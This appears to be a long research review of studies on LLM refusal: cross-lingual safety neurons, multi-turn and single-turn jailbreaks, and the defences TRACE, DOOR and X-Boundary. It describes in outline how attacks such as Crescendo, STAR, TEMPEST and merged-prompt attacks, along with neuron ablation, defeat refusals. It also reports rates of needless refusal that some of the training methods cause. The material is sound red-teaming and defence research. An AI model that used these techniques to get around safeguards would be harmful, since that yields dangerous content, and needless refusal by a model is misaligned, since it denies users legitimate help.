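To find the neurons that matter for refusal, the researchers switched off individual neurons in the attention layers, which move information between words, and measured how much the model's output changed for harmful requests and for harmless ones. A language's safety neurons are those among the 3% with the largest effect on harmful requests but not among the 3% with the largest effect on harmless ones. Its shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons for English.

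Switching off shared safety neurons made the models less safe in other languages. On translated AdvBench requests, the attack success rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the rates by less than half a percentage point. An attack counts as successful here if GPT-4o judges that the reply fulfils the harmful purpose of the request, so the rate is close to a violation rate.

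Switching off the safety neurons that other languages share with English raised attack success by 6 to 12 points across the two models and two test sets. Switching off all the safety neurons of each language raised it by 26 to 37 points. The larger rise is partly due to disabling more neurons, but it also suggests that neurons outside the shared group contribute substantially to safety. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that other languages rely strictly on the shared neurons is therefore stronger than this evidence supports.

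The team then trained only the English safety neurons, which hold less than 0.6% of the models' weights. The training data were 802 harmful requests with refusals, in English and in translation. They compared this with training on the English data alone, and with training the same number of random neurons on the data in all languages. The table gives attack success rates averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Afrikaans, Nepali and Thai:

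| Test set and model | No added training | English data only | All languages, random neurons | All languages, English safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Gemma-2-9B | 7.77% | 42.88% | 1.48% | 0.33% |
| AdvBench, Qwen3-8B | 15.60% | 12.20% | 9.59% | 1.13% |
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.22% | 7.22% | 5.19% | 0.22% |
| MultiJail, Gemma-2-9B | 10.93% | 23.49% | 5.12% | 1.59% |
| MultiJail, Qwen3-8B | 19.86% | 21.72% | 19.46% | 8.75% |
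| MultiJail, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.47% | 10.98% | 13.06% | 2.22% |

Training on English data alone made Llama much safer, made Gemma much less safe and had a mixed effect on Qwen. Zhang and colleagues say this is because what a model learns from English data does not carry over to other languages. That could explain a lack of improvement in those languages, but not why Gemma's attack success rate rose to more than five times its original level after training on refusals.

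When training targeted the safety neurons, adding the translated data gave lower rates than English data alone for every model and test set. For Gemma and Llama, training random neurons was enough to get most of the improvement over the original model, so the data accounted for much of it. But for Qwen on MultiJail, training random neurons made almost no difference, while training the safety neurons cut the rate by more than half.

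The team also left one language at a time out of the training data. When they left out Bengali, the success rate of attacks on Llama in Bengali still fell from 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the test set. Refusal training can therefore protect a language it did not cover. But the data still included English and several other languages, so this doesn't show that English alone would have been enough.

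### Why sharing components is not enough

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) extended the idea from single neurons to connections between them. Two of the researchers also worked on the February paper, so the two studies are not fully independent. The new study looked for safety neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, rather than in the attention layers.

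It counts two neurons in neighbouring layers as connected if they are active together more consistently on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if changing the activity of the first produces an unusually large change in the second. These connections make up a language's safety pathways, and its shared pathways are the ones it has in common with English. Replacing the activity along the shared pathways with its average level on harmless requests raised the attack success rate in other languages on translated AdvBench from 31% to 53% for Llama and from 33% to 92% for Qwen. Doing the same to random pathways of the same size had almost no effect.

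Miao and colleagues argue that an overlap between two languages doesn't guarantee transfer. At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on the training examples, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A step based on English examples helps another language only if the same changes also reduce the error in that language.

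Let *e* be the gradient for refusing in English and *x* the gradient for refusing in another language, both limited to the weights on the shared pathways. Let α be the importance that the training gives to examples in the other language, with English examples counting as 1. For a small step, refusal in the other language improves if

*e · x* + α(*x · x*) > 0

The first term, *e · x*, multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. It is positive if the two languages mostly need the same weight changes and negative if they mostly need opposite ones. The second term comes from training directly on the other language and is never negative. With only English data, α is zero, so refusal transfers only if the first term is positive.

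If the languages share just two weights, and *e* is (3, 1) and *x* is (1, −4), then *e · x* is 3 − 4 = −1. Training on English therefore makes refusal in the other language slightly worse, even though the languages share both weights. Since *x · x* is 1 + 16 = 17, including the other language's examples at a tenth of the importance of the English ones raises the total by 1.7, to 0.7, and refusal in the other language improves.

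This first-order condition shows how English-only training could help one model and harm another, and why a small amount of data in other languages might stabilize the result. "First-order" means that it treats the effect of each training step as proportional to the gradient, which is accurate only for very small steps. Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. The derivation also assumes that refusal in each language depends almost entirely on that language's own pathways. A similar condition holds for any two tasks that share weights, so it alone can't establish that English and Bengali gradients agree.

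Miao and colleagues measured how the shared neurons' activity differed between harmful and harmless requests, then compared that difference in English with the difference in each other language. The patterns were more similar on the shared pathways than on random ones, for every language and all three models. This supports the idea that the models use these neurons in similar ways across languages, but it is indirect evidence about training, because two languages can produce similar activity and still need different changes to a model's weights.

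The August paper also includes training on English data alone, and for Gemma-2-9B the result is the opposite of the February study's. Gemma's average attack success rate fell from 3.80% to 1.16% on translated AdvBench and from 12.32% to 3.87% on MultiJail. The two studies trained different parts of the network and tested partly different languages, either of which might explain the reversal. For Qwen, English-only training lowered the AdvBench rate from 22.79% to 5.88% but raised the MultiJail rate from 15.17% to 23.39%. That increase is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists a MultiJail rate of 28.11% for the unmodified Qwen, averaged over 12 languages.

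These results conflict, so the 2026 experiments can't show whether refusal training in English alone usually helps other languages. But translated data gave lower attack success rates than English alone in every comparison in both papers.

### Comparison with MPO and the costs of training

Both 2026 papers compare their methods with MPO, a multilingual training method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025. MPO uses a model's behavior in a language where it is already safe as a reference and trains the model to match it in the other languages. Miao and colleagues point out that such methods generally need many good replies and additional training for every target language.

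Their comparison gives these attack success rates, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili:

| Training | Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 3.80% | 12.32% | 24.39% | 34.92% |
| MPO | 2.19% | 7.36% | 3.11% | 6.22% |
| Safety neurons | 1.00% | 3.30% | 1.81% | 5.27% |
| Safety pathways | 0.19% | 2.29% | 1.00% | 4.58% |

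MPO achieves most of the possible improvement on Llama, so the newer methods add little. They help more on Gemma, especially in Bengali, where MPO lowered the MultiJail rate only from 20.32% to 16.51%, while training the safety pathways lowered it to 4.13%.

The ranking is less certain than the precise figures make it look. On AdvBench in Bengali, the unmodified Llama has an attack success rate of 72.88% in the February paper and 40.12% in the August paper, yet both papers report exactly 7.10% after MPO. Many other results for older methods are also identical, which suggests that the teams reused earlier figures for those methods but measured the original models again, possibly under different conditions. The February paper also gives the same pair of results for adapter training on Gemma and on Llama, which is probably a copying error.

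Neither paper reports how MPO affects general ability or needless refusals. Both teams tested how their own methods affect mathematics and general knowledge in several languages. Zhang and colleagues report that training all of Gemma's weights on the multilingual refusals cut its knowledge score from 79.0% to 12.9%. Random guessing on a test with four options would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Training only the safety neurons gave a score of 79.4%. For Qwen, the same method lowered the knowledge score from 85.0% to 84.1% and raised the mathematics score from 55.1% to 56.4%. Training the safety pathways changed the scores of Llama and Qwen by about one point or less.

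The February paper offers only examples as evidence that its models still answer harmless requests, such as the trained Qwen giving a recipe for a dessert called a "chocolate bomb". Miao and colleagues measured refusals with XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After they trained the safety pathways, needless refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. They give a single XSTest figure for each model, so it would not reveal a larger increase in one language, such as Bengali or Swahili.

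## Refusals in single prompts and in longer conversations

A model bases each reply in a chat on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. It may therefore answer a harmful request that it would refuse as a first message. A user can also spread one harmful aim over several messages, none of which states it in full.

Since 2024, researchers have reported many multi-turn attacks that get harmful answers from models that refuse most of the same requests in a single message. Some conclude that refusal training doesn't transfer well from single exchanges to conversations, but multi-turn attackers usually also put in more effort. They read each reply, adapt the next message and try again after a refusal. To show that the turns themselves matter, an experiment has to keep this effort equal between single-message and multi-turn attacks.

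### Early evidence from 2024

Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Speak Out of Turn*, tested commercial models with the 520 AdvBench requests in three forms. They sent each request as it stood. They also split it into milder questions, up to four per request, and asked these one at a time in a conversation. As a control, they put such questions together in one message. GPT-4 judged whether each exchange as a whole was harmful, so the figures are violation rates. The last column uses questions that the researchers split by hand:

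| Model | Original request | Milder questions in one message | Milder questions over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 9.6% | 39.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 12.9% | 49.2% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.6% | 21.7% | 81.0% |

For every model, spreading the questions over several turns raised the rate more than splitting the request did. This was also true when GPT-4 split the request. In conversations, GPT-4's rate was then almost the same (38.3%), and Claude 2's rose to 62.3%.

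The size of the effect is much less certain. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, labelled only 8.5% of the GPT-4 conversations unsafe. Zhou and colleagues read some of the disputed cases and agreed with GPT-4's labels. They think GPT-4 is better at recognising harm spread over a conversation. But they used only GPT-4 to judge the single messages, so they could not check the comparison between one message and several with a second judge.

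The two forms differ in more than the number of turns. A conversation gives the judge several full replies to check for harm, instead of the one reply that a single message produces. The last question in a conversation can also build on the model's earlier answers, which don't yet exist when all the questions arrive at once.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) later used human testers to hold the conversations. Most of them had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They attacked four versions of Llama-3-8B, each with a different added defence, using 240 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Up to three testers tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as a success only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged that the reply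 fulfilled the request.

The testers succeeded with 70.4% of the requests against CYGNET, a defence whose developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, they did better than six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. A successful attack took them 13 to 17 minutes on average. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defences but resisted people less well, so a defence's rank against automated attacks may not predict its rank against people.

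Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn. That doesn't show that they needed more than one, because testers could use as many turns as they liked and no group was limited to a single message. Skilled people spending up to half an hour on a request may well have found single prompts that worked too. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated results, and suggest limiting testers to one turn in future work.

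### Automated attacks on newer models

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 general models and several specialised ones with 3,000 harmful requests that require scientific knowledge. Without any attack, the general models' violation rates ranged from 10.6% for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 to 87.8% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. These rates are close to compliance rates, because GPT-5 judged the replies under instructions to count any direct compliance as a violation, including partial answers and answers presented as educational.

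The team then ran three single-turn attacks on four models and a multi-turn attack called Crescendo on four models, using 300 of the requests. Only OpenAI's o4-mini was in both groups:

| Model | Plain requests | Three single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 23–25% | 19–30% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | Not tested | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0% | Not tested | 95.3% |
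| Gemma-3-27B | 80.3% | Not tested | 95.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 28% | 80–88% | Not tested |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36% | 43–74% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 82–88% | Not tested |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that single-turn safety "does not reliably transfer to multi-turn dialogue". The results for o4-mini fit this conclusion, since the three single-turn attacks barely worked on it and the multi-turn attack nearly always did. But the multi-turn attack was also stronger. It used a second model, GPT-4.1, to write the messages and score the replies, while Jiang and colleagues describe the single-turn attacks as simple. The comparison therefore can't show how o4-mini would have responded to single messages from an equally capable attacker.

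Llama-4-Maverick, by contrast, lost most of its protection under single-turn attacks. It gave violating answers to 28% of plain requests and to at least 80% of requests under each of these attacks, which is not far from the rates that the multi-turn attack reached on other models.

A larger test followed in December 2025. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran an automated attack called TEMPEST on ten models from eight developers, the largest with a trillion parameters. TEMPEST holds several conversations about the same request in parallel and drops the unpromising ones. Young used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set, and counted a success when the judge gave a reply the highest score for harm. The table also gives the average number of messages that each model received per request, over all of these conversations:

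| Model | Attack success rate | Average turns reported | Messages sent per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3.6 | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 9.8 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 11.4 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 22.7 | 42.6 |
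| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 17.2 | 28.0 |

Mistral Large 3 gave a harmful answer to the opening message for all 100 requests. The attack was designed for conversations, but in practice it was a single-turn attack against this model and nearly so against Gemma. These two results therefore don't show whether refusals weaken over a conversation.

The high turn counts at the bottom of the table show how persistent the attack had to be, not how long the conversations were. Young limited each conversation to five turns, so an average of 22.7 must include messages from several conversations. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, almost never complied with the plain requests in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests. Under TEMPEST it complied with 78 of 100 different requests, but only after receiving about 80 messages per request.

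Model size did not predict which models would resist the attack. The clearest difference was that it succeeded 97% of the time on Kimi K2 but 42% of the time on Kimi K2 Thinking, which writes out extended reasoning before it answers. Young tested only one pair of models that differed in this way.

All these rates may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, served as the main judge, and was one of the ten targets. When Young had a version of Llama Guard check 500 conversations, the two judges agreed on 78.8% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.54), and DeepSeek found harm more often. Young ran no single-turn attacks on these models and instead cites single-turn results from earlier papers on older models.

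### Separating turns from effort

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, come closest to separating the two. They argue that each exchange changes the model's internal state and can move it gradually from refusing to complying. To study this, they built an automated attack called STAR, which runs for up to seven turns. It counts as successful when GPT-4o gives a reply the highest of five scores for violating policy. These are the success rates of STAR and seven earlier attacks on HarmBench requests:

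| Attack | Form | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Single-turn | 12.5% | 3.0% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | Single-turn | 39.0% | 3.0% | 18.7% | 36.0% |
| CodeAttack | Single-turn | 70.5% | 39.5% | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| CoA | Multi-turn | 17.5% | 3.4% | 25.5% | 18.8% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 46.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 84.5% | 66.5% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
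| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 94.3% | 67.9% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| STAR | Multi-turn | 94.5% | 74.0% | 89.0% | 85.5% |

The best multi-turn attack beat the best single-turn attack on all four models. But on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, CodeAttack did better with one message than CoA and Crescendo did with several. CoA did badly despite using several turns, so having several turns is not enough by itself to overcome refusal.

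Crescendo succeeded more than 90% of the time against four models in Jiang and colleagues' test, but 46% to 62% of the time in Li, Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and requests, and Li, Zhang and colleagues counted only the most harmful replies as successes. The success rate of a multi-turn attack therefore depends heavily on the set-up.

In the most informative experiment, the full STAR attack succeeded on 94% of the JailbreakBench requests against Llama-3-8B. When the researchers removed only the dialogue history, so that the model received a series of separate single prompts, the success rate fell by 25.5%. The remaining rate is roughly 70%, whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original rate.

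Li, Zhang and colleagues emphasise that this was the largest drop from removing any one component, and conclude that the failure fundamentally relies on accumulated history. But the attack kept about three-quarters of its success without the earlier conversation, which can also be read as evidence that most of its power came from how it worded and revised its messages. The history still contributed something, at least for this small model from 2024.

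Measurements inside Llama-3-8B also suggest that the first turn of an attack matters more than gradual build-up. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activity in its last layer pointed along the refusal direction. The value was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of an attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third, so about 94% of the fall happened in the first turn. The researchers point out that harmless technical discussions also produce low values, so a low value doesn't by itself mean that safety has failed.

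In another experiment, the researchers kept the final request fixed and changed the conversation before it. The model complied less often when they shuffled the earlier exchanges or removed some of them. It also complied less often when they inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation.

This is good evidence that conversation history can affect whether a model refuses, but it doesn't measure how much conversations weaken refusal in general. If the test started from conversations in which the attack had worked, as seems likely, almost any change to them would reduce compliance. The model also complied less often when it had the last two exchanges than when it had only the last one, which fits poorly with the idea that the effect builds steadily over a conversation.

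The effect of inserted refusals suggests that a conversation can strengthen a model's safeguards as well as weaken them. A refusal stays in the context and makes another more likely. STAR avoids this by leaving refusals out of the conversation history the model receives. A person using an ordinary chat window can't do this without starting a new conversation, so STAR's success rates may overstate the risk from a single uninterrupted conversation.

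### The same words in one message or several

Another way to isolate the effect of multiple turns is to compare the same attacker messages sent as a conversation and as a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using the 537 successful conversations that Li, Han and colleagues had collected from human testers. They merged the tester's messages from each conversation into one prompt, using three fixed formats, and sent both versions to four models.

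If *P* stands for the user's messages and *A* for the model's replies, the model's third reply in a conversation is

*A*₃ = model(*P*₁, *A*₁, *P*₂, *A*₂, *P*₃)

while its reply to the merged prompt is

*A* = model(*P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃)

Apart from the formatting, the merged version lacks only the model's earlier replies. If refusal fails because the model builds on those replies, the merged prompts should be much less effective.

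Ha and colleagues had GPT-4o score each final reply from 0 to 1 for harm and counted 0.25 or more as a success. They report rates of 70.6% to 95.9% for the merged prompts, which is higher than the original conversations on every model. However, those figures count a success if any of the three formats worked, so they compare three attempts with one. Averaging the three formats gives a fairer comparison:

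| Model | Original conversation | Merged prompt, average of three formats | Merged prompt, any of three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |

On average, merging the messages made the attacks more effective against two models and less effective against the other two. The average across all four was 76.8% for the conversations and 78.5% for the merged prompts. The merged prompts were therefore about as effective as the conversations, although the reported range suggests they were clearly better.

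The conversations did produce more of the most harmful replies, with about 25% of their final replies receiving the maximum score of 1, compared with about 20% for the merged prompts. The model's earlier answers may help it give a fuller final one, or it may write less about each question when it answers them all at once.

This comparison is fairer to multi-turn attacks than most, but it isn't conclusive. The testers wrote their messages in response to replies from particular defended models, and Ha and colleagues replayed those messages to other models unchanged. This removed one of the main advantages of a conversation, the chance to adapt to each reply. The merged prompts also benefited from work that skilled people did over several turns. The experiment shows that a single message can often succeed as an attack, but not that an attacker would have found that message without a conversation.

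In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for transfer. They pair inputs with the same meaning but different structures, such as a single message and the same text split over several turns. A model meets their standard if a safe reply to either input in a pair guarantees a safe reply to the other.

A model can give harmful answers equally often in single messages and in conversations and still fail the standard. Suppose it gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 requests in single messages and to 10 of the same 100 in conversations. If the two sets of 10 don't overlap, 20 of the 100 requests get a harmful answer in one format but not the other. Those 20 pairs fail the standard, even though neither format is safer overall.

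Broomfield and colleagues wrote 4,136 harmful instructions, each in single-turn and multi-turn form, that asked for replies in English code, Welsh or Tamil. They tested eight models from the GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families and report that the models are "differently vulnerable" to the two forms. This supports the view that a prompt's structure affects safety even when its meaning stays the same.

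It is weaker evidence about everyday conversations, because the instructions themselves were also in code. A reply scores zero for harm whether the model refuses or fails to decode the instruction, so some of the difference between the two forms may reflect how well the model understood them. Any score above zero counted as a success, which is a low threshold compared with the 0.25 that Ha and colleagues required on the same scale.

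These comparisons suggest that conversation has a smaller effect than the highest success rates imply. Earlier turns can change whether a model refuses, and attacks succeeded less often without them in both Zhou and colleagues' controls and the STAR experiment without history. But the same words often work about as well in one message, and strong single-turn attacks defeat some models. Much of a rise from 25% to 95% under a multi-turn attack therefore probably reflects how poorly these models resist a determined attacker in either setting, rather than protection that fails to transfer from single prompts to conversations.

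A clean test would give the same attacker the same number of messages in two conditions, one where the messages can continue a single conversation and one where each message starts a new conversation. Removing the history from STAR comes close, but the published result covers one small model. These studies also concern people or programs trying to get harmful answers, so they don't measure how often refusals fail in long conversations where nobody is attacking.

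### What is known about current models

The multi-turn attacks above were tested on models from 2025 or earlier, and the STAR experiments used older ones. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on requests that represent real conversations. This comparison can show whether one model is safer than the other on those requests, but not whether either would refuse a request as a first message and answer the same request after several turns.

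Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to nearly 99% of a set of single requests that Anthropic chose. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the same model gave violating answers to 17.7% of plain single requests about hazardous science. To show how well refusal holds up in conversations, a developer would need to publish single-turn and multi-turn results for the same requests, because the choice of requests could easily affect the results more than the number of turns does.

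## Safety training on single exchanges tested in conversations

Developers can teach a model to refuse harmful requests in conversations by training it on whole conversations, which are expensive to produce, or by training it on single exchanges and relying on that training to carry over. TRACE, a method from October 2026, and the earlier DOOR take the second approach, while X-Boundary and STREAM use data from multi-turn attacks. Results from these four methods suggest that training on single exchanges can provide much of the protection, but only with some training methods, and that it usually makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

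### DOOR and the weakness of ordinary preference training

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO, the common form of preference training, is poorly suited to teaching refusal. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the safe and the harmful reply, and its training pressure fades once the gap is wide. Let *s* be the safe reply's current probability divided by its probability before training, and *h* the same ratio for the harmful reply. In simplified form, the pressure from an example is proportional to

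*h* / (*s* + *h*)

Both ratios start at 1, so this value starts at 0.5. If the harmful reply becomes a tenth as likely and the refusal stays as likely as before, the value drops to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Most of the training pressure is then gone, even though the model is no more likely to give the refusal it was supposed to learn.

DOOR uses separate parts of its training to raise the probability of the refusal and to lower the probability of the harmful reply. The refusal part keeps its full strength throughout. DOOR also adds the opening of a harmful reply to some requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. This somewhat resembles a conversation in which the model has already started to help, although each example is a single exchange. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the words that matter most for refusing.

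Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in conversations they generated with the multi-turn attack Crescendo. They report that their approach made models more robust to both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The TRACE team later found much smaller benefits.

### How TRACE learns from single exchanges

TRACE makes three changes to ordinary preference training on its 400 pairs of safe and rejected replies.

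The first is to give the words of the safe reply different weights. TRACE compares the original model with a copy from which somebody has removed the refusal direction, so the result of a removal attack serves here as a measuring tool. For each token *j* in the safe reply, it calculates

*r*ⱼ = log *p*(token in the original model) − log *p*(token in the copy)

A high value means that the token depends on the model's tendency to refuse. In a reply beginning "I cannot", the value may be highest at "cannot", but the model has to begin the sentence before it can get there. TRACE therefore passes some of the credit back to earlier tokens:

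*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + 0.5 × *G*ⱼ₊₁

If *r* is 0.6 for "I", 1.0 for "cannot" and zero afterwards, "cannot" gets a *G* of 1.0 and "I" gets 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. The training then puts more weight on the start of the refusal.

TRACE's second change is to train against only parts of the rejected reply, because suppressing all of it would also suppress harmless words. It selects up to ten positions where the rejected token has gained the most probability relative to the original model. Suppressing only that token could let the model use a synonym, so TRACE trains against it together with other tokens to which the model gives high probability at that position. Some of these alternatives may be harmless, and the method doesn't guarantee that every harmful one becomes less likely.

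The third change penalizes the size of the training gradient, which discourages large changes to the model. This penalty replaces the harmless examples that DOOR and similar methods use to preserve general ability.

### When single-turn training should transfer

*TRACE* proves that good results on single requests can't guarantee safety in conversations. If a model has at least a 5% chance of failing at each turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, its chance of failing at least once in ten turns is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

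The paper then derives a limit on the expected number of harmful replies in a conversation:

risk ≤ [1 − *ρ*(1 − e^(2*ε* − *Δ*))] × *B* + *L*

*B* is the total probability that the original model would give to harmful next words in the conversations that an attacker has with the trained model. *ρ* is the share of *B* at points that match a training example with the same harmful aim. *Δ* measures how strongly training suppressed harmful words in those examples, and *ε* measures how much the probability of those words can differ between the single request and the conversation. *L* is any increase in risk elsewhere.

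Suppose *ρ* is 0.8, *Δ* is 2 and *L* is zero, so training has made harmful words about 86% less likely in the matching examples. If the probability of these words differs by a factor of at most 1.65 between a single request and a conversation (*ε* = 0.5), the limit is about half of *B*. If it can differ by a factor of up to 2.7 (*ε* = 1), the limit doesn't fall below *B*. Transfer therefore depends on the model responding similarly to the same harmful aim in both settings.

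The team did not measure any of these quantities in its trained models. *B* is not the original model's own risk, because that model would have had different conversations. The formula gives sufficient conditions for transfer, but the evidence that transfer happens comes from the experiments.

### TRACE's results in conversations

The team trained five open models and tested them with seven multi-turn attacks. Two attacks replay fixed messages, and one of these uses messages that Li, Han and colleagues collected from human testers. The other five, including Crescendo, STAR and X-Teaming, adapt to the model's replies. An attack counts as successful if a judge finds any reply in the conversation harmful. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for six attacks, and a specialised classifier judged the replies to the human testers' messages.

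The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven attacks. The team retrained every comparison method on the same 400 single exchanges:

| Model | Before added training | DOOR | X-Boundary | Best comparison method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 59.7% | 57.5% | 53.1% (W-DOOR) | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 60.9% | 58.9% (DPO) | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 49.9% (W-DOOR) | 27.3% |
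| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.9% (doubtful) | 50.0% | 50.8% | 42.8% (W-DOOR) | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 54.7% (X-Boundary) | 34.4% |

TRACE produced the lowest attack success rate for every combination of model and attack. For the three smaller models, it cut the average rate by more than half without training on any conversations. The reduction was smaller for Qwen-3.6-27B, the newest of the five models, where the rates for two of the attacks fell by less than two percentage points. The team trained the 27B models for less time and changed only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference.

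X-Teaming remained the hardest attack to stop, succeeding 54% of the time on average and 77% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. It used about 70 turns per request, which gave it many chances to succeed.

Only some of the comparison methods' weak results show a failure of transfer. After ordinary refusal training on the 400 exchanges, the single-turn attack GCG succeeded against Llama 25.9% of the time, up from 18.6%, so this training hadn't worked well on single prompts either. X-Boundary on Gemma is a clearer case of failed transfer, because it cut GCG's success rate from 18.0% to 7.8% but the multi-turn average only from 62.3% to 57.5%.

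DOOR was also at a disadvantage because the shared training examples did not include the harmful openings it normally adds to requests, so the comparison apparently left out one of the method's main features. For the two 27B models, the team ran W-DOOR without its usual word weights or harmless examples.

The paper's tables also appear to contain copying errors. The seven original results for Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B, so the table above marks their average as doubtful. Six of W-DOOR's seven results for Qwen-3.6-27B also match its results for Llama. These errors make the exact margins uncertain, but they don't affect TRACE's own figures, which differ between models.

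Of the parts of TRACE that the team removed, the word weights mattered most. Removing them raised Llama's average from 27.1% to 50.4%, and adding them to ordinary DPO lowered the average from 58.9% to 41.3%. Weighting each word only by its own *r*, without passing credit back to earlier words, raised TRACE's average to 43.6%. Removing the second change, which suppresses harmful alternatives, raised it to 34.9%.

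The team used Llama's scores on the reported tests to choose TRACE's settings, which probably inflates the Llama results. The other models used similar settings, and two of them improved about as much as Llama, so this tuning is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

### What TRACE costs

General ability changed little, with scores on MMLU (knowledge) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) falling by at most 1.23 percentage points. Both are multiple-choice tests, so they don't measure whether a model has become too quick to refuse.

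The team measured needless refusals only for Llama, using the harmless requests in XSTest. TRACE raised the refusal rate from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a weaker gradient penalty the rate was 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%, but attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time on average against TRACE and 59.3% against W-DOOR. At its strongest setting, TRACE cut attack success to 23.6%, but the model refused 47.5% of the harmless requests. More frequent refusal therefore doesn't fully explain TRACE's advantage over W-DOOR, though it partly explains TRACE's lowest attack success rates.

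XSTest consists of single prompts. In one conversation that the paper reproduces, a model listed common criticisms of political leaders and then refused to discuss which of them people make about the current president. The results don't show how common such refusals are in conversations.

### Adding conversation data: SafeMTData and X-Boundary

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, used their own attack, ActorAttack, to build SafeMTData, a training set of 1,680 multi-turn safety examples. ActorAttack approaches a harmful subject through questions about related people and things. They tested the examples with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful answers, so that the model can't continue them. Circuit breaking protected models against multi-turn attacks better when the training used these examples than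 when it used single-turn data.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, provide the closest comparison between the two kinds of data. They trained three models with circuit breaking, first on single-turn data and then on the same data plus material from SafeMTData. The last column averages four tests of needless refusal:

| Model and training data | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Needless refusals |
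|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no added training | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, single-turn | 36.5% | 5.0% | 18.0% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, single-turn and SafeMTData | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no added training | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-turn | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-turn and SafeMTData | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 31.0% |
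| Mistral-7B, no added training | 70.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 12.1% |
| Mistral-7B, single-turn | 46.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
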